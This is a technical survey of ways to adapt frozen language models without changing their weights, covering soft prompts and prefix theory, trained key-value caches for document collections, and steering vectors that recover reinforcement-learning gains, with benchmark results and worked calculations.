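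Other differences from real models matter more. The theorem covers a single layer without normalisation, and it requires an exact output vector, whereas a language model only needs the right token to get the highest score. Wang and colleagues leave extending the two-example result to several layers for future work. Their separate theorem for deep models assumes that every attention and feedforward block shrinks differences between inputs. Such a network never produces the same output for two different inputs, so no prompt can make it fit a dataset where two inputs share an output. But larger prompt vectors can break this assumption, and when the team trained a soft prompt on LLaMA 7B, the prompt's norm kept growing until the loss levelled off.

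The paper also compares how many trained values each method needs to memorise data. For some sets of n examples, a one-layer model needs at least n prompt vectors, which is n × d values in a model of width d. A LoRA can memorise n examples with a number of values proportional to n × d. Both counts are of the same order, so these results alone don't show that LoRA stores examples more efficiently.

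### Prefixes as universal approximators

In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov describes trying to complete the negative result by looking for two functions that no single transformer could be prompted to perform both of. He found none. He and his supervisors instead proved, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function given a suitable prefix.

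The prefix works as a table of samples from the target function. Each position's key marks a point in the input space, and its value stores the desired output there. The keys nearest a new input's query get the highest attention scores, and attention returns a weighted average of their values. Scaling up the keys concentrates the average on the closest samples, and adding positions spaces the samples more closely.

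This is consistent with the 2023 result, because the relative attention among text tokens never has to change. The text attends almost entirely to the prefix, so λ is close to 1 and p determines almost all of the output. The swapping problem remained unsolvable because both texts gave the same query. For functions of whole sequences, three attention layers are enough. The 2024 construction first compresses the sequence into a single number, so that different texts give different queries.

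The prefix may have to be extremely long. For inputs on an m-dimensional sphere, with m at least 8, the proof guarantees an error of at most ε if the prefix is long enough, and the length it requires grows as ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²). For m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by 2³⁷⁸, or about 6 × 10¹¹³. If developers train the weights instead, the number of parameters is usually estimated to grow as ε to the power −m, so for m = 8 halving the error multiplies it by 256. Petrov notes that the bound may be loose, which means much shorter prefixes might work. He also thinks training on real data is very unlikely to produce the weights that the construction for sequences needs.

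*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) similarly criticises earlier universality proofs for designing the weights to suit the prompt. It calculates that one such construction would need a prompt with more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ neurons to memorise two tiny input–output pairs.

More recent work removes the need for specially designed weights. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a soft prompt can make a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions. They compute the prompt by solving systems of linear equations, and the network again averages over stored samples. Accuracy depends on a trade-off between the prompt's length, the size of its vectors and the width of the network.

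An untrained network has no skills to elicit, so the prompt has to encode the entire function. These theorems show that frozen weights do not impose an absolute limit, but the prompts in their proofs store answers point by point. The soft prompts that worked on T5 had at most a few hundred thousand values and relied on what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Moving the prefix out of the attention average

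The share of attention that a prefix receives depends on the length of the text. If every position had the same score, a 32-position prefix would get 25% of the attention alongside 96 text tokens and 0.1% alongside 32,000. Training can raise the prefix's scores to compensate, but scores high enough for long texts would drown out short ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* blames this trade-off, rather than fixed attention patterns, for the method's poor results on current models. Its solution is to take the prefix out of the average and add a separate term:

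a′ᵢ = aᵢ + φ(qᵢ)M

Here φ is a simple fixed function and M is a trained matrix. The text keeps its full weight, and the added term does not shrink as the text gets longer.

After training on one example per class from BigBench, a set of varied reasoning tasks, LLaMA2-7B-Chat reportedly scored 71.2% with the new method, 67.4% with LoRA and 21.3% with an ordinary prefix. Full fine-tuning scored only 38.8%, which suggests that the team had not tuned every baseline well for so little data. In a larger test, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 50,000 critiques of mathematical solutions. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the new method scored 60.0% and LoRA 47.5%. On Minerva-Math, the new method scored 62.5% and LoRA 23.9%. The Minerva-Math gap is surprisingly wide for two methods trained on the same data, and a replication by another group would be useful.

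The redesigned prefix is also close to an ordinary layer. M multiplies an activation, as a weight does under Jurafsky and Martin's definition, and the paper notes that with a trainable φ the added term is effectively a small feedforward network. The base model's weights remain fixed.

### How much text one vector can hold

Several of these arguments treat a prompt as storage, and experiments can measure its capacity directly. In an early test, Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B a single input. The 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary produced 24,426 different continuations, while different values of a trained vector produced at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

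In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector before a passage of text and optimised it until the frozen model could predict the passage from it. They trained a new vector for each passage. They counted a passage length as successful if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct text before each one. They used 50 passages from old books for each length, and repeated the test with fan fiction published after October 2024, which the models could not have memorised. They also tested random sequences of words, where knowledge of English helps little.

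They measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed, to separate its contribution from the model's own ability to predict text. The last column is that figure divided by the number of values in the vector.

| Model | Tokens held, books | Tokens held, random words | Bits supplied, books | Bits per trained value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 0.4 |
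| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 1.2 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector of 4,096 numbers held 1,568 tokens, or very roughly 1,200 words. The result was the same for the new fan fiction. With random words, the vector held half as many tokens but nearly the same number of bits (4,541), so it seems to have a fixed capacity in bits, and predictable text uses less of it per token. At 16 bits per number, the vector could in principle hold 65,536 bits, of which the model could use about 7%.

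Capacity depends on the base model as well as on the size of the vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B use vectors of the same width, but the Llama model's vector held nearly three times as many bits. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B. The rate of 1.2 bits per value is somewhat below the 2 bits per parameter that earlier work found for ordinary weights. At 1.2 bits per value, 20,000 trained values would hold about 3 kilobytes.

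### Stored text and new skills

A vector that makes a model recite a passage may not help it answer questions about that passage, and it gives the model no information about other passages. A skill has to work on inputs that were not in the training data. The LoRA learned one such skill, counting digits, but the prefix of equal size did not. Trained caches are better evidence that a prefix can store information useful in practice, because a model can answer questions from the documents they hold.

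Stored text can still lead to new abilities if the base model is good at learning from text. A model could write out instructions held in a trained vector and then follow them like any others in its context. Petrov and colleagues predicted in 2023 that prompting would fail to teach translation into a language the model had never seen, even with many translated sentence pairs. Petrov's thesis cites later evidence against this prediction. Large commercial models translated Kalamang, a language with a single grammar book, nearly as well as humans when given parts of the book in the prompt. A follow-up study traced the success to the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. In a model that reads from left to right, every text prompt corresponds to some prefix, so a prefix can do at least as much as a text prompt.

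*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tests the limits of prompting on a task where the best possible prediction is known. A model learns to predict flips of many coins, whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A prompt made of flips can adapt this model to one coin, because a long prompt with 70% heads makes it predict about 0.7 from then on.

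Now suppose every coin comes from one of two types, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. After ten heads in a row, the right prediction is almost exactly 0.8, but the model's original rule gives 11/12, or about 0.92. Extra flips change the counts the rule uses, but they don't make it a rule for choosing between two coins. In the experiments, soft prompts consistently improved predictions on their target tasks, but they could not adapt the model optimally to a mixture of two coins. Training the weights is more flexible because it can change how the model updates its predictions after each flip. A large language model has learned far more varied ways of updating on evidence than a coin predictor, and it is an open question how often it would meet the same limit.

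## Document collections trained into key-value caches

Most of the prefixes described so far have at most a few hundred positions, and they tend to bring out abilities the model already has. Eyuboglu and colleagues train longer ones to supply information that the model lacks. Each of these trained caches, or Cartridges, covers one body of text, such as a company's annual report or a patient's medical file. A user can load the same Cartridge for every question about a report, and it takes up far less memory than the cache the model would produce by reading the report. The design is a simplified form of prefix-tuning, and the main change is that the model writes its own training data.

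### From a document to a trained cache

A developer first chooses the number of positions, p. With L layers and keys of width d, the number of trained values is:

L × p × d × 2

The starting values matter a great deal. Li and Liang needed a temporary extra network to keep prefix training stable. Eyuboglu and colleagues start from the keys and values the model produces when it reads the first p tokens of the document. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about the medical records of fictional patients, caches that started this way reached 55.3% accuracy. Starting from the keys and values of unrelated text gave 51.3%, and starting from random numbers gave 29.9%. The first position stays fixed because training it made some runs unstable. It belongs to a marker that begins every text and receives a lot of attention whatever follows.

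The model then writes questions and answers about the document, a process the paper calls self-study. Software cuts the document into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens and gives the model one chunk with a general instruction, such as to ask a question or request a summary. The model writes the question or request, and a second copy, which sees the chunk but not the instruction, writes the answer. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) used the same method on a 114,000-token set of patient records and generated about 131,000 question-and-answer pairs, more than one per token.

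The last step is distillation, with the same frozen model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the chunk in its context. The student has the cache instead. Both process the same question and answer, and training adjusts the cache to bring the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's:

loss(Z) = Σ KL( F(· | c, x₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ F_Z(· | x₍<ᵢ₎) )

Here Z is the cache, c is the chunk, x is the question and answer, F is the frozen model, and the sum runs over every token i of every pair. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ t log(t/s), where t and s are the probabilities the teacher and student give each possible next token. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. For example, suppose the next token is a drug dose. The teacher gives 0.7 to "50", 0.2 to "fifty" and 0.1 to everything else, while the student gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The divergence is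 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.13. Gradient descent reduces the divergence by changing only Z.

Making a cache takes far more computation than reading the document. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that a good cache for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Diaz (2025), in *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, reproduced one of their LongHealth caches with Llama 3.2 3B, using 3,072 training steps of 65,536 tokens each, or about 200 million tokens for a text of just over 100,000. At 4N FLOP per token for training and 2N for reading, where N is the number of model parameters, training this cache took about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 4,000 times as much as reading the text once. This estimate excludes generating the questions and answers.

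### Why training on the text alone fails

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, skipping the questions and training the cache to predict the document itself, in this case a company's annual filing. The cache memorised the text almost perfectly and used 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but the model then did badly on other kinds of request, such as reasoning about the figures. Every training example was a stretch of the filing, so the training rewarded the model only for continuing the text. Kuratov and colleagues used the same method to train their vectors to recite text.

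Self-study changes both the data and the loss, and both changes help. One comparison used the same synthetic conversations with two losses, ordinary next-token prediction and distillation. On the translation test described below, next-token training scored 24.9 on chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation in short runs of characters, and distillation scored about 33. On LongHealth, next-token training scored 47.6% and distillation scored 51.3%. Distillation gets more information from each example because it uses the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives as well as the token that came next. Scores were still rising with more training, and Eyuboglu and colleagues think a longer run might close the gap.

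More varied questions also improved translation. Using five kinds of instruction instead of one general kind raised the translation score from 24.1 to 32.0. It made no difference on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, perhaps because most of those questions can be answered with a single fact.

### Medical records, research papers and Kalamang

On average across the benchmarks, the trained caches performed as well as the same model with the text in its context and used 38.6 times less memory. A server with caches of this size could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second because more users' caches fit on one GPU. The memory saving depended on the material and was about 10-fold on LongHealth and 100-fold on QASPER. Methods that shrink an ordinary cache by dropping or merging entries began to lose quality once they had halved its size.

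The hardest test was translation from Kalamang, the language with a single grammar book, into English. The book's source file runs to 484,000 tokens, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's context window holds only 128,000. Self-study works on one chunk at a time, so the model never has to process the whole book at once. With the trained cache, the model scored 11.0 chrF points higher than it did with the first 130,000 tokens or so of the book in context. It also matched the score it got with a 60,000-token version in context, which the benchmark's creators had cut down to the material relevant to translation.

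Among the methods covered so far, this is the clearest case of trained values giving a frozen model new knowledge. The model had to translate new sentences, so reciting the book would not have been enough. A good translation also depends on facts about Kalamang that a better prompt could hardly have drawn from the model's weights.

The 484,000-token figure probably overstates the amount of knowledge, because it counts the book's LaTeX source, including formatting commands. The full-book material that Laguna and colleagues use for the same test is 138,435 tokens. A 60,000-token selection also worked just as well for the model. Distillation also limits what a cache can add, because the teacher is always the same frozen model with a passage in its context. The cache can hold more material than the model can read at once, but the training includes no examples of using that material better than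 the model already does.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also stored the same texts in LoRAs that took up as much memory as the caches, and the caches did better. On Kalamang, a cache of about 0.6 GB beat the LoRA by 4.5 chrF points. On LongHealth, the best cache scored 55.6% and the best LoRA 47.25%, and larger LoRAs scored lower. The biggest difference was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge unrelated to the documents. The model scored 54.3% with the largest cache loaded and 45.3% with the largest LoRA.

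This reverses the result from Petrov and colleagues' counting task, which a LoRA learned and an equally large prefix did not. Counting required a computation that the small model could not already perform, whereas answering from a document suits a cache because it requires facts and ordinary attention to look them up. Matching the two methods' memory use also pushed the largest LoRA to a rank of 1,632, far above the usual range, so the MMLU result is weak evidence about LoRAs of normal size.

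### Keys that locate and values that store

Unlike a soft prompt, a trained cache has separately trained keys and values. Diaz compared copies of a cache saved during training and found that the values often changed direction ten times as much as the keys. Diaz therefore proposes that the keys route attention to the right position, while the values hold the compressed text.

To test this, Diaz trained two caches from the same starting text, one on LongHealth and one on unrelated material, and then replaced the LongHealth cache's keys with those of the other cache. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 200. The last column is the overlap expected if the two sets of correct answers were independent.

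| Model | Own keys | Swapped keys | Correct both times | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 57 | 40 | 20 |

The total scores fell only a little, which Diaz takes as evidence that caches can share keys. But of the 76 questions the Llama 8B model had answered correctly, it still got only 34 right, not many more than chance would give. The caches were also weak to begin with, since random guessing on these five-option questions would get 40 right. Diaz notes that most of them had a quarter to a sixth of the training of the best ones in the original paper. The finding that keys move less than values is better supported, because it also held in the full-length reproduction.

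Diaz connects the result to the theorem that a prefix cannot change the relative attention among text tokens. The swap doesn't test that theorem, since it changes keys inside the cache rather than the attention among the question's tokens.

### Loading many caches at once

If caches could be combined freely, a developer could train one per document and load whichever were needed. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that caches can be combined without retraining. They trained caches on the annual filings of AMD, Pepsi, American Express and Boeing, loaded them in pairs, and asked questions that required both filings. The model assigned higher probability to the correct answers when given both caches than when given only one, or when given as much of the two filings as fitted in its context. Both baselines lacked some of the necessary information, so the experiment shows that two caches can be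 used together, but not that they work as well as the two full texts would.

The claim fails for larger numbers of caches. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained one cache for each of the 20 LongHealth patients, with Qwen3-8B as the base model and about one cache position for every 20 tokens of text. With separately trained caches, the model scored 73.6% when it had only the right patient's cache and 26.0% when it had all 20, which is lower than the 37.5% it scored without any records.

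They fixed this by training the caches together. In three quarters of the training examples, the student has only the relevant cache. In the rest, it also has a random selection of the others, while the teacher still has only the relevant text. To keep its loss low, the student has to get its answer from the relevant cache and ignore the others.

| Training | Right cache only | All 20 caches |
|---|---|---|
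| Each cache separately | 73.6 | 26.0 |
| Jointly, up to 10 at once | 78.9 | 56.4 |
| Jointly, up to 20 at once | 79.0 | 77.8 |

The model scored 87.4% when given the text of the right patient's records, which is higher than its score with the caches. But when given the text of ten patients' records together, it scored only 65.5%, well below its score with the jointly trained caches. Changing the order of the caches made no difference. When the right patient's cache was missing, accuracy dropped to between 27% and 31%, which suggests that each cache stores its own patient's information and that joint training does not spread this information across the caches.

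Hardalov and colleagues write that nobody had explicitly tested combining caches before, but they overlook the experiment with pairs. The two results are compatible if interference grows with the number of caches. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) also notes that the original claim rests on pairs, and places its own experiments between the two cases.

Attention is a weighted average, which may explain why two caches might work together and 20 might not. Suppose each cache was trained alone and attracts four times as much attention as the question's own text, or 80% of the total when it is the only cache loaded. With two such caches loaded, each gets 44%. With 20, the right one gets 5% and the 19 wrong ones share 94%. Real scores depend on the question, so the right cache should get more than 5%. But if keys change little in training, as Diaz found,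 and are never trained alongside another cache's keys, they may not help the model much in choosing between similar medical records.

Joint training also scaled to hundreds of documents. Hardalov and colleagues kept at most 20 caches on the GPU and replaced half of them every ten steps. The table gives scores with the correct cache loaded, grouped by the number of text tokens each cache position replaces.

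| Collection | No text | Full text | 2 tokens per position | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth: patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| QuALITY: stories and essays | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| QASPER: research papers | 19.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 (3 tokens) | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| FinQA: earnings reports | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |
| TechQA: technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

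The earnings reports are another strong case of new knowledge, since the model could answer almost none of the questions without them. They were also by far the hardest to compress. Storage space alone does not explain this, because even at the highest compression a report of about 1,000 tokens had 17 positions, or about 1.25 million trained values, while Kuratov and colleagues stored longer passages for recitation in a single vector of 4,096 values. Calculating with figures from a table seems to require storing them in a more usable form than reciting them does.

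The training questions were also part of the problem. Hardalov and colleagues found that the questions generated in self-study tended to cover the prose and leave out the numbers in the tables. In a test with ten earnings reports, better questions from a 120-billion-parameter model raised the score from 55.9 to 62.7, and drawing more questions from longer documents raised it to 64.7. Reading the reports directly gave 66.8. The larger model wrote only the questions, and Qwen3-8B still wrote the answers.

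Putting a whole collection into a single large cache worked less well than jointly training several smaller ones. On LongHealth, one cache of 20,000 positions scored 70.5%, while 20 jointly trained caches, with under 12,000 positions in total, scored 77.8% when all were loaded. For collections too big to load at once, a text retriever can choose which caches to load, though retrieving the text itself remains a strong alternative.

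### Questions unrelated to the document

A model with the wrong patient's cache did worse than a model with none. Laguna and colleagues found similar harm in ordinary use, when someone loads a cache and then asks about something else. They loaded unrelated caches into Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 4, then tested the models on general knowledge and on following instructions with checkable requirements. Performance on both dropped, and it dropped more than when the model had the whole unrelated document in its context.

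The errors were often invented quotations. When asked about the Dalai Lama's birth, one model with patient records loaded cited a record that supposedly gave the year as 1955. The records contain no such statement, and the right answer was 1935. When asked for a short biography of John Doe, a model described a man with pancreatic cancer, and the response passed every automatic check on its format.

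When Laguna and colleagues asked questions about documents other than the loaded one, models with a trained cache also rarely responded that the information was missing. They did so in at most 10% of cases, compared with 36% to 98% for models with an ordinary full or reduced cache or with no document. The researchers attribute this to the training objective, which covers only questions about the document and so never penalises the model for using the cache when it is irrelevant. Longer training did not help, and an instruction to ignore the document when it was off-topic did not reliably help.

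These results qualify the first paper's finding that a larger cache barely affects general knowledge. MMLU scores hardly changed between the smallest cache and the largest, but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding a cache in the first place. The paper's appendix gives a score of 60.0% as the starting point for the LoRA comparison and 54.7% for the smallest cache, so even a small cache may have lowered the score by about five points.

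Two simple changes removed most of the harm. The first was to mix general questions into the training data, using the answers the model gives without any document as targets. Making these questions 1% of the data already helped, and 5% restored much of the lost ability with little or no loss on questions about the document. The second was to add a router that compares each incoming question with the self-study questions and loads the cache only if they are similar enough. It accepted more than 90% of relevant questions and rejected more than 90% of irrelevant ones.

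Laguna and colleagues also tested Attention Matching, which keeps some of the document's original keys and solves directly for the best-fitting new values by least squares. It interfered less with answers to unrelated questions than trained caches did, but retained less information from the longest documents. Because it does not use gradient descent, defining training as gradient descent would exclude it.

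### When the caches outgrow the model

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and its keys and values are each 1,024 numbers wide because groups of attention heads share them. One cache position therefore contains 36 × 1,024 × 2 = 73,728 numbers. At 16 bits each, 1,000 positions take up about 141 MiB, matching the figure Hardalov and colleagues report. The trained numbers outnumber the model's 8 billion weights beyond about 108,500 positions (8 billion ÷ 73,728). The table repeats the calculation for two other models in the family and shows how much text a collection of that size would represent.

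| Base model | Values per position | Positions equal to the weights | Text at 2 tokens per position | Text at 20 tokens per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57,344 | 10,500 | 21,000 tokens | 210,000 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 73,728 | 108,500 | 217,000 tokens | 2.2 million tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 131,072 | 244,000 | 488,000 tokens | 4.9 million tokens |

Some trained caches already contain more values than the base model has weights. The cache for the LongHealth collection, with one position for every two tokens, has 117,184 positions, or 8.6 billion trained values. The cache for the 407 research papers in QASPER, with one position for every three tokens, has 638,400 positions and 47 billion values, nearly six times the number of weights in the base model.

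At this size, freezing the base model no longer saves much memory. Gradients and optimiser averages make the memory needed for a cache about four times as large during training, so training 108,500 positions at once would take around 58 GiB in addition to the model. Hardalov and colleagues therefore moved caches on and off the GPU.

A count of trained values overstates how much these collections change the model. Only the loaded caches affect an answer, and the average LongHealth cache at two tokens per position has 432 million values, about 5% of the number of weights. Half the values are keys, which training may barely change. Diaz suggests freezing the keys, which would halve the number of trained values, possibly with little loss of quality.

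If Qwen3-8B processed 108,500 tokens of plain text, its key-value cache would also contain 8 billion values, in the same format as a trained cache of that length. A forward pass would compute these values from the text, without any training.

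## Steering vectors that reproduce the gains of reinforcement learning

A steering vector holds a few thousand values, whereas a trained cache can hold billions because it has to store the contents of a text. The network adds the same vector to a layer's output at every position, whatever the prompt. Even so, several research groups have found that a small set of these vectors can give a frozen model most of the improvement it would get from reinforcement learning on all its weights.

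### Averaged vectors and trained vectors

The older way to obtain a steering vector involves no gradient descent. A researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers, records the hidden state at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h | refuses) − mean(h | answers)

If the two averages are (2, 5) and (1, 1), then v is (1, 4). Adding v to the hidden state makes refusal more likely, and subtracting v makes it less likely.

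A trained steering vector s starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Gradient descent then adjusts s to reduce a loss or raise a reward. Since s is added to the hidden state hᵢ at every position i, its gradient is a simple sum:

∂loss/∂s = Σᵢ ∂loss/∂hᵢ

The terms on the right are the activation gradients, which the backward pass already computes to reach lower layers. An averaged vector points in a direction that correlates with a behaviour, while a trained vector points in whatever direction improves the score, and these directions can be very different. From here on, "steering vector" means a trained one unless otherwise noted.

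### The same vector as a bias

A steering vector added right after the feedforward network has the same effect as a change to that network's bias b₂. If y is the hidden state before the network, u the network's normalised input, f its nonlinear function and z the layer's ordinary output, then:

z + s = y + f(uW₁ + b₁)W₂ + (b₂ + s)

Suppose b₂ is (0.1, 0), s is (0.5, 0.2) and the other terms sum to (0.3, −1.2). The output is (0.9, −1.0) whether the software adds s after the layer runs or reads the combined bias b₂ + s = (0.6, 0.2) from the weight file.

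A developer can therefore store the same trained values inside or outside the weight file. In a model with a bias b₂, merging the steering vector s into b₂ overwrites the existing values. If training has changed only b₂, the developer can subtract the old bias from the new one to get a steering vector and store it separately. Many current models, including Llama and Qwen, have no b₂. For these, the developer would add a new entry to the file and make a small change to the code, leaving every original weight the same. Where the values are stored doesn't affect what the model can do, but it could determine whether a rule about weights applies.

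An 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers and a hidden state 4,096 numbers wide, so one vector per layer comes to 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 values, or about 0.0016% of the model. At 16 bits per value, the vectors take up 256 kilobytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model.

### Training vectors on reward

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector per layer in four models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, its mathematics version, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, they compared the vectors with LoRA and with training all the weights.

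For each problem, the model makes N attempts, and a program gives each one a reward r. Training then uses the advantage of each attempt, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem:

aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_N)/N

If one of four attempts is correct, it has an advantage of 0.75 and the other three have −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, so training depends on the model succeeding occasionally.

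The paper's main finding is that the vectors match the accuracy of fully trained models, though an appendix looks for the cause of a gap that remained in some cases. Sinii and colleagues suspected that the gap came partly from adding the same vector at every position, so they also trained a rank-4 LoRA on the last matrix of each feedforward network. This LoRA adds a different vector for each token. For the Llama models, it has about 2.4 million values, 18 times as many as the steering vectors.

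The vectors needed learning rates 5 to 1,000 times higher than full training did. Yin and colleagues used the same settings for every method, which may explain why they got almost no improvement from VeRA when it trained only 0.003% as many values as a 1.5-billion-parameter model contains. Training one vector per layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B involves about the same share. If reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trained values, as they concluded, the minimum is probably lower than their results suggest.

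Training so few values can still be slow, because freezing the weights doesn't make the model generate its attempts any faster. The runs took between 2.5 and 120 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, and the longest was on a Llama model.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, gives more detailed scores for two models. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models picked each token at random according to its probability.

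| Setup | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, always the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector, after a well-chosen layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| One vector after every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Vectors in every layer achieved 97% of the improvement from full training for Qwen and 96% for Llama, measured from the first row. But part of this improvement doesn't require training. The untrained Llama gained 9.8 points, two thirds of what full training added, when it always picked the most likely token. Measured from the second row, the vectors achieved 95% of the improvement for Qwen and 88% for Llama.

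The averages also hide differences between benchmarks. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard American math competition, Qwen scored 30.0 with full training and 18.9 with vectors. On the 2025 edition, it scored 13.3 with full training and 17.8 with vectors. Each edition has only 30 problems and scores varied a lot between runs, so neither gap is strong evidence that one method is better.

### What the vectors change inside the model

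The vector added after the last layer is the easiest to interpret, because no later layer processes it and it can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the original model's answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

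For Llama, the favoured opening was "Step" and the effect was smaller. When the most likely token was always chosen, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than using the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps making the same tokens more likely later in the answer, where they don't belong. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a similar result for Qwen3, in which starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

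Vectors at earlier layers can do more, because later layers respond to them. If we ignore normalisation and position encoding, the next attention layer turns s into a constant a added to every query, a constant b added to every key and a constant c added to every value. The comparison between positions i and j becomes:

(qᵢ + a) · (kⱼ + b) = qᵢ · kⱼ + a · kⱼ + (qᵢ + a) · b

The last term is the same for every j, so the softmax cancels it. The steering vector therefore multiplies the attention to token j by a factor that depends on a · kⱼ, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. This can change the relative attention among text tokens in the next layer, which a prefix cannot do in a single layer. But the factor for token j is the same at every position that attends to it, so the vector changes the ratio between two tokens' weights by the same proportion at every position. Because the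 attention weights sum to 1, the change to the values adds c to the layer's output.

In Qwen, the vector after the second-to-last layer produced most of its gain through the last feedforward network and hardly used attention. Adding it to the values of a single attention head accounted for the rest of the gain, while adding it to the queries or keys of any one head had little effect. The vector promoted words about the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and characters that start a comment in Python code. In Llama, no single head accounted for the part of the gain that came through attention.

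The vectors also worked to some extent in related models with the same width and number of layers. Sinii and colleagues moved a full set from one model to another and measured the gain as a share of what the receiving model got from its own vectors. Vectors from the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of that gain, and the figure for the Llama pair was 74%. From instruction-tuned to base, the shares were only 38% and 28%. In one case the transfer lowered the score, when vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B cost Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a third of what its own vectors would have added.

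Steering vectors found without backpropagating through the model may transfer less well to other models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar took a direction from a simple classifier of the model's activations, using 470 test items on 11 kinds of cognitive bias. The direction controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained for long reasoning.

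### Copying a reinforcement-learned model into vectors

The vectors can also learn from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) first trained models by reinforcement learning, then used distillation to train vectors in frozen copies of the original models. They tested five models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, science questions, code and instruction following. On most tasks, one vector in each of the chosen layers recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

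The default setup used one vector at each of 16 layers, the 5th to the 20th. For Qwen3-4B, whose hidden state is 2,560 numbers wide, that makes 40,960 values, or 0.001% of the model. The result held whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers used in training. Distillation still requires someone to train the teacher with reinforcement learning first, but it shows that the gains from that training can fit in a small file.

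The vectors recovered far less when the teacher had not learned by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, and some runs collapsed. In one set of comparisons, the training data included long solutions written by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Full training, LoRA and vectors did about equally well when teacher and student were similar, but full training did best and vectors worst when they were very different. Cai and colleagues suggest that a more distant teacher requires different corrections for different inputs, which a constant vector cannot supply.

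Vectors also did badly near the output. LoRA and full training of a single layer worked at every depth tested, but a constant vector in a late layer stopped improving early, even though its gradients were about as large as those in the early layers. To find out why, the team let the strength of the correction depend on the token:

h′ = h + B σ(Ah)

Here A and B are small trained matrices and σ is a nonlinear function. At rank 1, B is a single vector and σ(Ah) sets how much of it to add at each token. This improved results at all four late layers tested, but a version with the same number of values and a constant strength did not. At rank 16, the correction's results came close to those of training the full layer.

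A varying strength may help because the late vectors pointed towards words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which are useful when the model has made a mistake but unhelpful in most other places. Vectors in the early and middle layers had no such obvious connection to particular words, yet worked better. The layers after them can turn the same added vector into different effects on different tokens.

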